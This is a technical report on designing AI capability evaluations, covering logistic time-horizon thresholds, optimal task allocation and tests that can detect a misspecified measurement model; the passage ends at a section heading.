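# Designing AI capability evaluations that can detect a wrong measurement model

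## What an evaluation assumes when it reports a capability threshold

In a capability evaluation, researchers run an AI system on a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or whole software projects, to find out what the system can do. The raw results take much the same form in each case, a table with a row for every system and a column for every task, in which 1 marks a pass and 0 a failure. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls this table the response matrix. Evaluators publish a summary instead of the matrix. One such summary is a threshold, the difficulty at which the system's chance of success falls to a stated level (50% unless otherwise specified).

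The best-known threshold of this sort is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a paper from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). They measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. A system with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour. Their suite had 170 tasks, from single steps of about a second to projects of around 30 hours, and each system attempted each task about eight times. METR posts new results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using the same method with a larger suite.

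### From a table to one number

Take an invented system and 100 tasks, 20 at each of five lengths, with one run per task.

| Human time for the task | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes out of 20 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Here anyone can read off a threshold of four hours, because some of the tasks happen to sit exactly there. Real tables are more ragged, and to get from scattered passes and failures to a threshold the evaluator needs a measurement model, an assumed mathematical link between the system's ability, the difficulty of a task and the chance of success. Kwa and colleagues use the logistic model:

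p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the threshold, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% threshold. The quantity β(log h − log t) is the task's distance from the threshold in log-odds of success, measured in logits. It is positive for tasks shorter than h, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

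The evaluator knows t for each task and has to estimate h and β. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. For the table above, that gives h = 4 hours and β = 1.03. These values define the system's estimated success curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against task length.

Any other threshold now follows from the same two numbers. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the 80% threshold is the length t at which

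β(log h − log t) = log 4

and solving for t gives t = h·(1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% threshold of four hours and a slope of 1, the 80% threshold is one hour. With a slope of 2 it is two hours, and with a slope of 0.5 it is 15 minutes. Those are very different systems to rely on, though all three would appear in a headline as "four hours". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported 59 minutes at 50% and around 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope very close to 1. Under this model the 80% figure is no second measurement. It inherits whatever is wrong with the curve.

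### Why the threshold matters for risk

A developer that wants to release a powerful system may have to argue that it is not dangerous. The simplest argument, for as long as it holds, is that the system cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, will rely on such inability arguments. The developer names a dangerous level of capability and shows that the system lies below it. Most of the effort goes into justifying that level and showing that the evaluations are valid. *Safety Cases* (2024), a separate paper, sets out the steps. A red team, which plays the attacker, identifies strategies that could lead to unacceptable outcomes. It then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. The developer has to show that the system fails these tasks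 even after being trained to do them.

Time horizons are already used in arguments of this kind. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50% threshold of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It extrapolated the trend six months ahead to support its judgement that the risk was low, and also drew on the model's reasoning traces and assurances from OpenAI. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend.

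Underestimating a capability is more serious than overestimating it, because it lets a dangerous system through rather than perhaps delaying a harmless product. A confidence interval offers little protection against this error if the evaluator computed the interval from the wrong curve.

### Two theories of what a score measures

The logistic model comes from item response theory, a family of models that jointly estimate the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of test items. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives a test-taker of ability θ a chance σ(θ − b) of passing an item of difficulty b. The two-parameter version is σ(a(θ − b)), where a, the item's discrimination, sets how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing to account for lucky guesses. Statisticians cannot observe θ or b directly, so they infer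 both from the table of passes and failures.

Kwa and colleagues use log h for ability and log t for difficulty. Because t comes from timing humans, they do not need a large population of AI systems to find out which tasks are hard. They also give each system, rather than each item, its own slope, and they set the guessing floor to zero, although some of their shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions that a guesser would get right a quarter of the time. They found that the zero floor affects only the very weak early models.

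Even an average score depends on a measurement model, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper contending that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability. Averaging belongs to classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error that has a mean of zero and is unrelated to ability. Capability then means expected performance on that collection of questions, with every question counting equally. In item response theory, capability is a latent quantity that generates the answers, and its inferred value depends on which questions the system got right, so two systems with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Truong and Koyejo prove that in the special case where the Rasch model holds, the total score contains all the information in the data about ability. They conclude that one should test whether the model holds before trusting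 the total.

Jo and Wilson tried several theories on seven open-source language models and eight benchmark tasks. One of the Qwen models had the same accuracy on two of the tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Still, the average score and the latent ability mostly ranked the models in the same order. The argument therefore matters less for a leaderboard, which needs only the order, than for a threshold, because somebody will compare the threshold's value in hours with a fixed level.

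They also consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering heuristics, good enough if they correlate with what developers care about. They answer that anyone using a heuristic still has to assume which variation is noise. The objection seems fair for a team choosing between two training runs, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous.

### The assumptions that can fail

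A reported threshold depends on at least six assumptions. If one of them excludes the true success curve from the set of curves that the measurement model allows, statisticians call the model misspecified.

The first assumption is the shape of the curve. The logistic curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so making a task four times longer than the threshold lowers success by as many percentage points as making it four times shorter raises it. Software tasks need not follow this pattern. Kwa and colleagues call their fit fairly good but report a jump in success rates at one minute, where one of their sets of tasks ends and another begins. The logistic curve also assumes that more of the measured trait always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show that this assumption fails for tendencies such as risk aversion. A reckless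 system and a timid one both choose badly when offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, and success peaks somewhere between them. They model this with a product of two logistic curves, one rising and one falling.

The formula also sets the ceiling at 100%, since p approaches 1 as tasks get shorter. A real system may have a lower reliability ceiling, a success rate it does not exceed even on very easy tasks. Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a crash or an answer in the wrong format. If one run in ten fails this way, the system has no 95% threshold, but the formula will still produce one.

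The measurement model assumes that difficulty has a single dimension, such as task length. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 yes-or-no factors, among them whether the task involves a changing environment or a resource the system can use up. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. Longer tasks in their suite also tend to be messier, so the fitted slope of success against length partly reflects messiness.

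Even if length were the right dimension, the threshold would still depend on labeling the tasks correctly. Human completion times vary with who does the task. On a handful of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. Labels can also come from other test-takers' failures, as in item response theory, or from a language model applying a written rubric, as in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' work. An error from any of these sources moves a task along the difficulty scale and shifts the threshold.

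The likelihood calculation treats runs as independent, but runs on the same task are not. Suppose a system always solves five of ten four-hour tasks and never solves the other five. Eight runs on each task give 80 results and a success rate of 50%, but the evaluator has learned about only ten tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems. They allow for this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeats the estimate many times on resampled data, drawing first families of similar tasks, then tasks, then runs. They also give less weight to each task from a large family.

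Last, each score of 1 or 0 has to be correct. A faulty scoring program can record a pass as a failure or the reverse. The threshold also depends on what counts as a pass. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of a strict pass or fail, the threshold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours.

### Errors that more data cannot reduce

Sampling error comes from running these particular tasks and not others like them. In the invented example, if every assumption holds, a 95% interval for the threshold runs from about 2.4 to 6.7 hours. With four times as many tasks at the same five lengths, it would narrow to about 3.1 to 5.2 hours. METR's intervals narrowed in this way when METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number of very long ones. The upper end of the interval for the model Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 times the estimate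 to 2.3 times.

Adding tasks does not reduce the error from misspecification in the same way. Suppose the invented system follows the logistic curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1, except that one run in ten fails regardless of task length. Its true success rate is then nine tenths of the logistic value, and it falls to 50% at 3.2 hours. An evaluator who has only short tasks, half of them 15 minutes long and the other half one hour long, will see success rates near 85% and 72%. The logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at 5.5 hours. Another million tasks of the same two lengths would only narrow the interval around 5.5 hours, making the evaluator more confident in ruling out the true value of 3.2 hours.

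The results would not look odd either. The model has two adjustable parameters and the evaluator has two success rates, so the curve passes through both exactly and a test would find no gap between the curve and the data.

Suppose instead that the evaluator uses tasks of two hours and six hours. The estimate is 3.15 hours, which is almost right because the tasks lie on either side of the true threshold and the curve can't be far off between them. But the curve is still wrong. It predicts 95% success on seven-minute tasks for a system that never exceeds 90% on any task. The evaluator would have to run very easy tasks to discover this ceiling, and those runs would have provided little information about the threshold if the logistic model had been correct.

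Long tasks are expensive to build and time, so evaluators have few of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the thresholds of leading systems lay in 2025. An evaluator with a similar budget must choose the task allocation, meaning how many tasks and runs to place at each level of difficulty, before seeing any results. The problem is to choose tasks that let the same budget both locate the threshold and test the curve it is estimated from.

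## Theory: where to place tasks if the model is right

If we assume the measurement model is correct, the aim is to find the task allocation that gives the most precise estimates for a fixed number of runs. Statisticians call this kind of problem optimal experimental design. Toxicologists use it to choose the doses at which they test a poison, and the same mathematics applies to AI evaluation, with task length in place of dose.

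### What one run tells

Write x for a task's distance from the threshold in logits, so that x = β(log h − log t) and the chance of success is p = σ(x). Let y be 1 if the run passes and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood of the result is

ℓ = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

If a small change in the assumed x changes ℓ a lot, the result separates neighbouring values of x well. Fisher information is the average squared rate of that change. For the logistic curve dp/dx = p(1 − p), which makes the rate of change of ℓ simply y − p. The average of (y − p)² is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p). Since x moves by β for each unit of log h, the information that one run gives about the log threshold is

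I(log h) = β² p(1 − p)

The information from one run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This product peaks at 0.25 when p = 1/2, and drops to 0.16 at 80% success and about 0.01 at 99%. One run at the threshold therefore gives about as much information as 25 runs on tasks the system passes 99% of the time. Results are also most random at p = 1/2, but the success curve is steepest there. Information equals the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the result, so the steeper slope outweighs the added randomness.

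Truong and Koyejo use the same expression to choose exam questions, and note that asking a frontier model for 1 + 1 reveals almost nothing about its ability. In *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, Atkinson and Woods (2015) recommend keeping success rates between 15% and 85% as a rule of thumb. That range excludes the very easy tasks, where a reliability ceiling would be most visible.

The information from independent runs adds up, and the inverse of the total is a lower bound on the variance of an unbiased estimate. If the slope β is known and all n runs are on tasks at the threshold h, the standard error of log h is about 2/(β√n). For a hypothetical system with a threshold of four hours and a slope of 1, 100 such runs give a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 5.9 hours.

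### One level for the threshold, two for the curve

The best allocation depends on the criterion. A c-optimal allocation minimizes the variance of the estimate of one chosen quantity. If that quantity is the 50% threshold and the evaluator knows the slope, the formula above implies that every run should use a task at the threshold, because a run anywhere else adds less information.

Evaluators rarely know the slope, though. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 four-hour tasks and sees 60 passes. The odds of success are 1.5, so the estimated threshold is 4 × 1.5^(1/β) hours. This gives 6 hours if the slope β is 1, 9 hours if it is 0.5 and 4.9 hours if it is 2. The evaluator cannot tell which estimate is right from results at a single task length.

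With two unknowns, the information becomes a two-by-two matrix. A unit change in β moves x by x/β, so the matrix depends on three averages over the runs:

A = average of p(1 − p)
B = average of x·p(1 − p)
C = average of x²·p(1 − p)

A measures information about the threshold, C measures information about the slope, and B reflects how strongly errors in the two estimates are correlated. The joint confidence region for log h and β is roughly an ellipse with area proportional to 1/√(AC − B²). A D-optimal allocation minimises this area by maximising the determinant AC − B². The same allocation is optimal if the evaluator describes the curve by a different pair of numbers, such as its 50% and 80% thresholds.

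Two levels of difficulty are always enough. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews a proof by Mathew and Sinha. For any allocation, however spread out, there is a distance c at which p(1 − p) equals that allocation's A. Moving all the runs to +c and −c leaves A unchanged, and C either stays the same or rises. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (Yang and Stufken, 2009) extends the result to the other common criteria and to any function of the two parameters, and also covers cases where the range of available levels is limited.

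For example, suppose the same four-hour system attempts 100 tasks, 20 each at 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 16 hours and 64 hours. If the model is right and the evaluator replaces them with 50 tasks of about 47 minutes and 50 of about 21 hours, the threshold estimate is just as precise and there is 25% more information about the slope, so there is no advantage to using five lengths instead of two.

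What remains is to choose c. With a share w of the runs at +c and the rest at −c, the determinant is

4w(1 − w) · c² · [p(1 − p)]²

where p is the success rate at +c. An equal split, w = 1/2, makes the first factor as large as possible. The product c·p(1 − p) is then largest where c(2p − 1) = 1, and solving this numerically gives c = 1.543. Cui (2022), in *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies*, gets the same value from an equation that also covers other curves. The D-optimal allocation therefore puts half the runs where the system succeeds about 82% of the time and half where it succeeds about 18% of the time. For the four-hour system, those are tasks of 51 minutes and 19 hours.

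At both levels p(1 − p) is 0.145 instead of 0.25, so this allocation is 58% as efficient for estimating the threshold as placing every run at the threshold. An evaluator would need 172 runs to match the precision of 100 runs at the threshold. With 100 runs, the interval widens to about 2.4 to 6.7 hours. But unlike the single-level allocation, this one also gives an estimate of the slope, with a standard error of about 0.17.

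The comparisons so far are per run and ignore cost. Suppose that cost is proportional to task length and that the slope is known to be 1. Per hour of task time, a 15-minute task then gives about 3.5 times as much information about the four-hour threshold as a four-hour task does. Evaluators on a tight budget therefore have a reason to use short tasks, but that is where the estimate relies most heavily on the assumed curve.

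### The best allocation depends on the answer

The levels ±1.543 are distances from the threshold, in units that depend on the slope, and the evaluator knows neither in advance. Straight-line regression with constant noise doesn't have this problem, because its D-optimal settings are the two ends of the available range regardless of the line's slope and intercept.

The simplest approach is a locally optimal design, in which the evaluator guesses the parameters and optimises as if the guess were right. Atkinson and Woods calculated how much efficiency the D-optimal allocation loses when the threshold guess is right but the slope guess is wrong. If the true slope is twice the guess, the tasks lie too far apart and efficiency drops to 57.6%. If the true slope is half the guess, the tasks lie too close together and efficiency drops to 74.5%. When the true slope is four times the guess, efficiency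 is 5.7%, and when it is a quarter of the guess, efficiency is 41.5%. Overestimating the slope is therefore safer than underestimating it.

A poor guess at the threshold also reduces precision. With a known slope of 1, four-hour tasks are 64% efficient for a system whose threshold is 16 hours and 22% efficient for one whose threshold is 64 hours.

Bayesian designs replace the single guess with a probability distribution over plausible values and maximise the criterion's average over that distribution. Khuri and colleagues computed several such designs for slopes anywhere between 1 and 5. When their results are converted to task lengths, the best allocation still has two levels if the evaluator knows the threshold to within about 10%. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a factor of 1.6 of the guess, the best allocation has three levels, with 22% of the runs in the middle one. If the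 guess could be off by a factor of about seven either way, it has eight levels with nearly equal shares of the runs.

The extra levels are meant to cover the places where the threshold might be, but they would incidentally also let the evaluator check the curve's shape. As evaluators learn more about a system from earlier tests, they will return to two levels under the same criterion.

The third approach is sequential. The evaluator starts from a guess, makes a few runs, re-estimates the curve and picks the next tasks accordingly. In computerised adaptive testing, for example, which Truong and Koyejo present for AI benchmarks, the program responds to each answer by selecting the question with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate. Adaptive testing needs a pool of tasks whose difficulty has already been measured. Khuri and colleagues consider testing in a few batches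 more realistic for most experiments, and this is probably also true for evaluations with day-long tasks.

When a sequential rule aims at a single threshold, its runs gather around one level of difficulty as the estimate settles. Khuri and colleagues warn that the slope then cannot be estimated very accurately. Atkinson and Woods add that such a rule may not even yield enough information to find that threshold, and that the experimenter has to keep varying the levels to make sure it converges.

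### Aiming at 80% or 99%

An evaluator may care more about the task length at which a system is reliable than about the length at which it succeeds half the time. Let L be the log-odds of the target success rate, so L is 1.39 for 80% and 4.60 for 99%. Errors in the estimated threshold and slope both shift the estimated task length for that success rate, and the slope error matters more the further L is from zero.

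A geometric method, Elfving's theorem, gives the c-optimal allocation for any such target. *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2021) sets out the construction. Applied to the logistic curve, it goes like this:

1. For each x, plot the point with coordinates √(p(1 − p)) and x√(p(1 − p)). The points trace a loop.
2. Add the loop's mirror image through the origin and stretch an imaginary elastic band around both.
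3. Draw a ray from the origin in the direction (1, L) and see where it crosses the band.

If the ray crosses the band where it touches the loop, all runs should be at that level. If the ray crosses a straight stretch of the band, the runs should be split between the two levels where that stretch ends, in proportions set by the crossing point. The straight stretches end at x = ±2.40, where success rates are 92% and 8%. A target between 8% and 92% therefore needs runs only at the target itself, while a more extreme target needs runs at two levels.

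For a system with a 50% threshold of four hours and a slope of 1, the best allocations are these:

| Target success rate | Task length at which the system reaches it | Best allocation | Runs needed, relative to the 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | all at 4 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 1 hour | all at 1 hour | 1.6 |
| 95% | 13 minutes | 91% at 22 minutes, 9% at 44 hours | 4.9 |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 76% at 22 minutes, 24% at 44 hours | 12 |

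In the last column, the relative width of the confidence interval is held constant. Khuri and colleagues computed a design for a 95% target that has the same two levels and shares.

The design in the bottom row is odd because it estimates where the system becomes 99% reliable without running any tasks near that length, and it spends a quarter of the runs on 44-hour tasks, which the system nearly always fails. It needs 12 times as many runs as the 50% target, while testing directly at 2.4 minutes would need about 25 times as many. The saving comes entirely from using the formula to extrapolate from 22 minutes down to 2.4. Someone who wants a 99% threshold in order to rely on a system has the least reason to accept that trade, because a reliability ceiling would make the formula wrong in exactly the range that wasn't tested.

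### Two levels leave nothing to test

Suppose an evaluator uses tasks of two lengths, t₁ and the longer t₂, and observes success rates r₁ and r₂. The maximum likelihood estimates are then

β = (logit r₁ − logit r₂) / (log t₂ − log t₁)
log h = log t₁ + (logit r₁)/β

where logit r means log(r/(1 − r)). As long as both rates lie strictly between 0 and 1 and the shorter tasks have the higher one, these equations have a solution, so any two lengths give the same perfect fit as the 15-minute and one-hour tasks did earlier.

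A lack-of-fit test uses the gaps between observed and fitted success rates, and here there are no gaps to test. Its degrees of freedom are the number of levels minus the number of fitted parameters, which is two minus two, or zero. Repeated runs on different tasks of the same length can show that those tasks differ in difficulty, but not how success changes between lengths or beyond them. Atkinson and Woods note that, in general, designs with only as many levels as parameters provide no way to check the model.

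How much harm this does depends on the target. In the earlier example, the four-hour system fails one run in ten whatever the task, which lowers its true 50% threshold to 3.2 hours. At the D-optimal lengths of 51 minutes and 19 hours, its expected success rates are about 74% and 16%, and the curve through them gives a threshold of 2.8 hours, which is a modest error. At the lengths that are best for a 99% target, the expected rates are about 83% and 7%, and the fitted curve gives a 99% threshold of 36 seconds, even though the system has no such threshold because its success rate never exceeds 90%.

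An evaluator could argue that a measurement model only has to be right near the quantity of interest. Atkinson and Woods mention a similar recommendation from dose finding, to use a model that behaves adequately around the target dose. This defence seems reasonable for a 50% threshold with tasks close on either side. It doesn't protect an evaluator who guessed the threshold's location badly or who reads other thresholds off the same curve.

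The choice of levels also depends on the model. For the probit curve, an S-shaped alternative based on the normal distribution, Cui finds that the D-optimal levels have success rates of about 87% and 13% instead of 82% and 18%. For a curve based on the Laplace distribution, whose steepness peaks sharply at the threshold, even the best two-level allocation is not optimal, and the algorithm adds a third level at the threshold. Bjermo and Miller (2026) use D-optimality to decide which test-takers should try out which new exam questions, and in *Algorithms for optimizing model-based incomplete block designs* they name this dependence on the assumed model as a limitation of the whole approach.

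If the logistic model holds, an evaluator can use Fisher information to calculate in advance how precise any allocation of runs can be, and so how much precision they would lose by spreading the runs over more task lengths. This calculation doesn't account for the value of being able to discover that the model is wrong. A third length would leave one degree of freedom for a test, and where to put it depends on which errors in the curve the evaluator wants to detect.

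## Theory: tests of fit and the designs that give them power

Whether a test of fit finds a fault in the success curve depends more on where the tasks lie than on which test the evaluator runs.

### Checks on a fitted curve

The oldest checks compare success rates with the curve length by length. Suppose the system passes y out of n runs at some length, where the fitted curve predicts a success rate of q. Pearson's statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by its expected variance:

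X² = Σ (y − nq)² / (nq(1 − q))

The deviance is twice the difference between the log-likelihood when every length has its own success rate and the log-likelihood of the fitted curve. If the logistic model is right and the groups are not too small, both statistics roughly follow a chi-squared distribution.

In the invented table that opened the report, the system passed 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1 of 20 tasks at the five task lengths. The fitted curve predicts 18.9, 16.1, 10, 3.9 and 1.1, so X² is about 0.03, far below the 5% cut-off of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom (five lengths minus two fitted parameters). This good fit is only weak evidence for the curve, because 100 runs gave the test little chance of detecting a problem such as a 90% reliability ceiling. That ceiling would have reduced the expected passes on the 15-minute tasks only from about 19 to 17, and a refitted curve would have absorbed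 part of that drop.

Real tasks rarely share exact lengths, so evaluators have to group them to test fit. Computing the deviance from single runs can't replace grouping, because in a logistic model that deviance depends only on the fitted probabilities and doesn't measure fit. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test groups tasks by predicted success rate, often into ten groups, but a sudden jump in success can average out inside a group.

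Some faults leave no gap between the fitted curve and the data at any task length. If every human time is five times too long, every task shifts by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, and the curve fits just as well with a threshold five times too high. There is also no gap if success really depends on messiness and messiness rises steadily with length.

An alternative is to compare the logistic curve with a richer one that contains it. To look for a ceiling, the evaluator adds a parameter c:

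p = c·σ(β(log h − log t))

The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from estimating c instead of fixing it at 1. When there is no ceiling, the best estimate of c is exactly 1 about half the time, because c cannot exceed 1. This lowers the 5% cut-off from 3.84 to 2.71.

The ceiling test concentrates its power on one fault. Power depends on the noncentrality, which is the amount that misfit adds to the statistic's expected value. The ceiling test needs a noncentrality of about 6.2 to detect a fault 80% of the time, while a general test with three degrees of freedom needs 10.9. However, the ceiling test may not detect a bend in the middle of the curve.

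In a posterior predictive check, the evaluator draws values of the threshold and slope from their posterior distribution, simulates a new table of passes and failures from each draw, and computes a chosen statistic on every simulated table. If the statistic's value on the real table lies far in the tails of the simulated distribution, the model fails to reproduce the feature of the data that the statistic measures.

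Whether the check can detect a wrong model depends on the statistic. The overall pass rate cannot reveal a poor fit, because fitting the curve already forces the model to match it. The number of failures on very short tasks is much better for detecting a ceiling on the pass rate. Even then, the check tends to be lenient because the same data are used to fit the model and to test it.

Cross-validation asks how well a model predicts results that it has not seen. A common score is ELPD-LOO, the expected log pointwise predictive density estimated by leaving one result out at a time:

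ELPD-LOO = Σ log p(yᵢ | all results except yᵢ)

The model with the higher total score predicts better than the other, but it may still predict poorly. For example, if both candidate curves rise to 100%, comparing them cannot show whether performance levels off below 100%. METR has also used cross-validation on its time-horizon data.

The score is also fairly insensitive to small faults. When the noncentrality is λ, the correct richer curve leads by about λ/2, with a standard error of about √λ. The ceiling test has 80% power at a noncentrality of 6.2, but the lead there is only about 3.1 with a standard error of about 2.5, which most people would call inconclusive.

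The choice of which data to leave out also affects what the evaluator can test. Leaving out one run while keeping seven others on the same task mostly tests whether the system is consistent. Leaving out a whole task tests prediction for a new task of a familiar length. Testing the curve's shape requires leaving out a whole range of lengths. For example, the curve fitted to the invented table predicts 0.14 failures on 40 one-minute tasks. Four failures would be very unlikely if that curve were right, but a system with a 90% ceiling would produce about that many.

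### Why repeated runs do not replace different tasks

All these checks need an estimate of how much success rates vary by chance. Repeated runs on one task give the wrong estimate, because they leave out the differences between tasks.

Let ρ be the correlation between two runs on the same task. With m runs per task, the variance of the average success rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by the factor

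1 + (m − 1)ρ

With eight runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 4.5, so 80 runs on ten tasks provide about as much information as single runs on 18 different tasks.

A Pearson test that treats those 80 runs as independent will reject a correct curve too often. If the same correlation holds at all five lengths, the statistic for a correct curve will be about 4.5 times too large, and a test meant to reject that curve 5% of the time will reject it about 63% of the time.

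With only one task at each length, an evaluator cannot use statistics to tell an error in the curve from a peculiarity of the task. Suppose the only one-hour task is unusually hard. A thousand runs would establish that the system does worse on it than the curve predicts, but not whether one-hour tasks in general are harder than predicted or just this one. Ten different one-hour tasks would help, because the evaluator could compare their average departure from the curve with the spread among them.

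Repeated runs are still useful because without them the evaluator cannot tell a system that reliably passes the same half of its tasks from one that passes every task half the time. Repeating a task also takes less work than building and timing a new one. But where new tasks are available, one run on each of 80 tasks tests the curve better than eight runs on each of ten. The calculations below assume independent runs on different tasks.

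### Placing tasks where a rival curve leaves a gap

Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed in 1975 to choose an experiment's design for its power to tell two models apart. Their criterion, T-optimality, works like this for measurements with constant, normally distributed noise:

1. Fix a rival curve completely, including its parameters, and treat it as the truth.
2. For any proposed allocation, let the assumed model fit the rival as closely as it can at the chosen levels.
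3. Compute the average squared gap that remains.
4. Choose the allocation that makes this remaining gap as large as possible.

The refitting in step 2 is essential because a large gap between two curves is no use for testing if changing the slope can close it.

Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, give an example where the assumed model is a straight line and the rival is the cubic 1 + x + x³, with x between −1 and 1. The line with the smallest maximum error is 1 + 1.75x, which leaves a gap of x³ − 0.75x. This gap reaches its maximum size of 0.25 at −1, −1/2, 1/2 and 1, with alternating sign. They prove that a T-optimal allocation places runs only at points where the gap is greatest in size. The share of runs at each point must be such that no other line would fit better.

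For harder problems, Atkinson and Fedorov gave a search procedure that Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018) restate in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*. Starting from any allocation of runs, the procedure fits the assumed model to the rival, finds the level where the two models differ most, and moves a small share of the runs there. It repeats these steps with smaller and smaller shares and converges slowly.

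Dette and Titoff show that, for nested models with a small departure, the remaining gap that T-optimality maximises is proportional to the noncentrality of the likelihood-ratio test. A T-optimal allocation therefore maximises that test's power in this case.

Passes and failures do not have constant noise. A gap of five percentage points is easier to see near 95% success than near 50%, because results vary less there. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007) therefore replaced the squared gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much log-likelihood a model loses per observation by predicting the wrong distribution. If the true success rate is p and the fitted curve predicts q, the divergence is

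KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The evaluator averages this over the runs and lets the assumed model choose its parameters to make the average as small as possible. The noncentrality for n runs is then approximately

λ = 2n × (smallest average KL)

*KL-optimum designs* (2012) describes the allocation that maximises this quantity as having the greatest power in the worst case. The worst case is the version of the fitted model that is hardest to tell from the truth. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the true and assumed models can change the allocation.

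Take the four-hour system with a 90% ceiling again. If tasks can be anywhere from one minute to 64 hours long, a numerical solution gives these three levels:

| Task length | 1 minute | 49 minutes | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 90% | 75% | 5% |
| Best logistic fit | 95% | 65% | 12% |
| Share of runs | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The logistic curve is too high at both ends and too low in the middle. The three gaps range from five to ten percentage points, but each contributes the same divergence per run, about 0.024. These lengths would be a poor choice for locating a threshold near three hours.

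With 100 runs, the noncentrality is 4.8, and a deviance test with one degree of freedom detects the 90% ceiling about 59% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 165 runs. The one-sided ceiling test detects it about 70% of the time with 100 runs. These figures assume the best possible allocation of runs and a correctly guessed rival model, so an evaluation that allocates 100 runs differently and finds no misfit has not ruled out a 90% ceiling.

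### Estimating an added parameter

T-optimality starts from one particular rival curve. Another approach is to build a larger model that contains the assumed one and choose tasks that estimate the extra parameters precisely. This is Ds-optimality, where s is the number of extra parameters. If M is the information matrix for all the parameters and M₀ is the block for those of the original model, the criterion maximises

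det M / det M₀

When there is only one extra parameter, such as the ceiling c, this means minimising the variance of its estimate while treating the threshold and slope as unknown.

Yousefi and Müller (2021) apply the idea to enzyme reactions in *Impact of the error structure on the design and analysis of enzyme kinetic models*. Two rival theories describe how a drug inhibits an enzyme, and neither is a special case of the other. A combined model, which Atkinson had suggested, adds a parameter that equals 1 under one theory and 0 under the other, so an experiment that estimates this parameter precisely can discriminate between the theories. The D-optimal design for estimating all four parameters, computed from one theory's fitted values, was 72% efficient for the discriminating parameter if that theory was right and 47% efficient if the other was.

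The Fisher information that a run gives about a reliability ceiling, c, depends heavily on the ceiling's true value. If c is 100%, a run on a one-minute task gives about 240 units, compared with 4 for a run on a one-hour task. If c is 90%, the figures are about 11 and 3. Very short tasks are more informative in both cases, but an evaluator who designs the test assuming there is no ceiling will greatly underestimate how many of them are needed.

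T-optimality and Ds-optimality are closely related. Dette and Titoff prove that, when the assumed model is linear in its parameters, a T-optimal design is also the best design for estimating the rival curve's coefficient when the experimenter adds that curve to the model. The criteria differ when the rival has several extra parameters. A T-optimal design then targets one fixed direction of departure from the assumed model, and it usually needs only one more level than that model has parameters. Under Ds-optimality, the design must make it possible to estimate every extra parameter.

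T-optimal designs have a practical weakness: they can have too few levels to estimate the alternative model. An evaluator might suspect both a ceiling and a guessing floor, which makes four parameters with the threshold and slope. A three-level allocation could reveal that the logistic curve is wrong, but it could not estimate the four-parameter curve that should replace it. Dette and Titoff found this shortage of levels to be typical. To compare designs in simulations, they had to move 2% of the observations in some T-optimal designs to a fourth level.

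In their simulations, with 50 observations each, no design was always the most powerful. For distinguishing a straight line from a cubic, the better design depended on the size and direction of the departure from the line. For distinguishing one exponential curve from a sum of two, the T-optimal design was the most powerful in some settings, and in another a Ds-optimal design failed almost completely. The Ds-optimal designs had a clearer advantage in estimation. In many of the exponential cases, the modified T-optimal design had at least twice their mean squared error, and for one parameter the error was about 20 times as large. An evaluator who intends to report a threshold from the richer curve if the simple one is rejected therefore has good reason to prefer a Ds-optimal design.

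### Weighting estimation against discrimination

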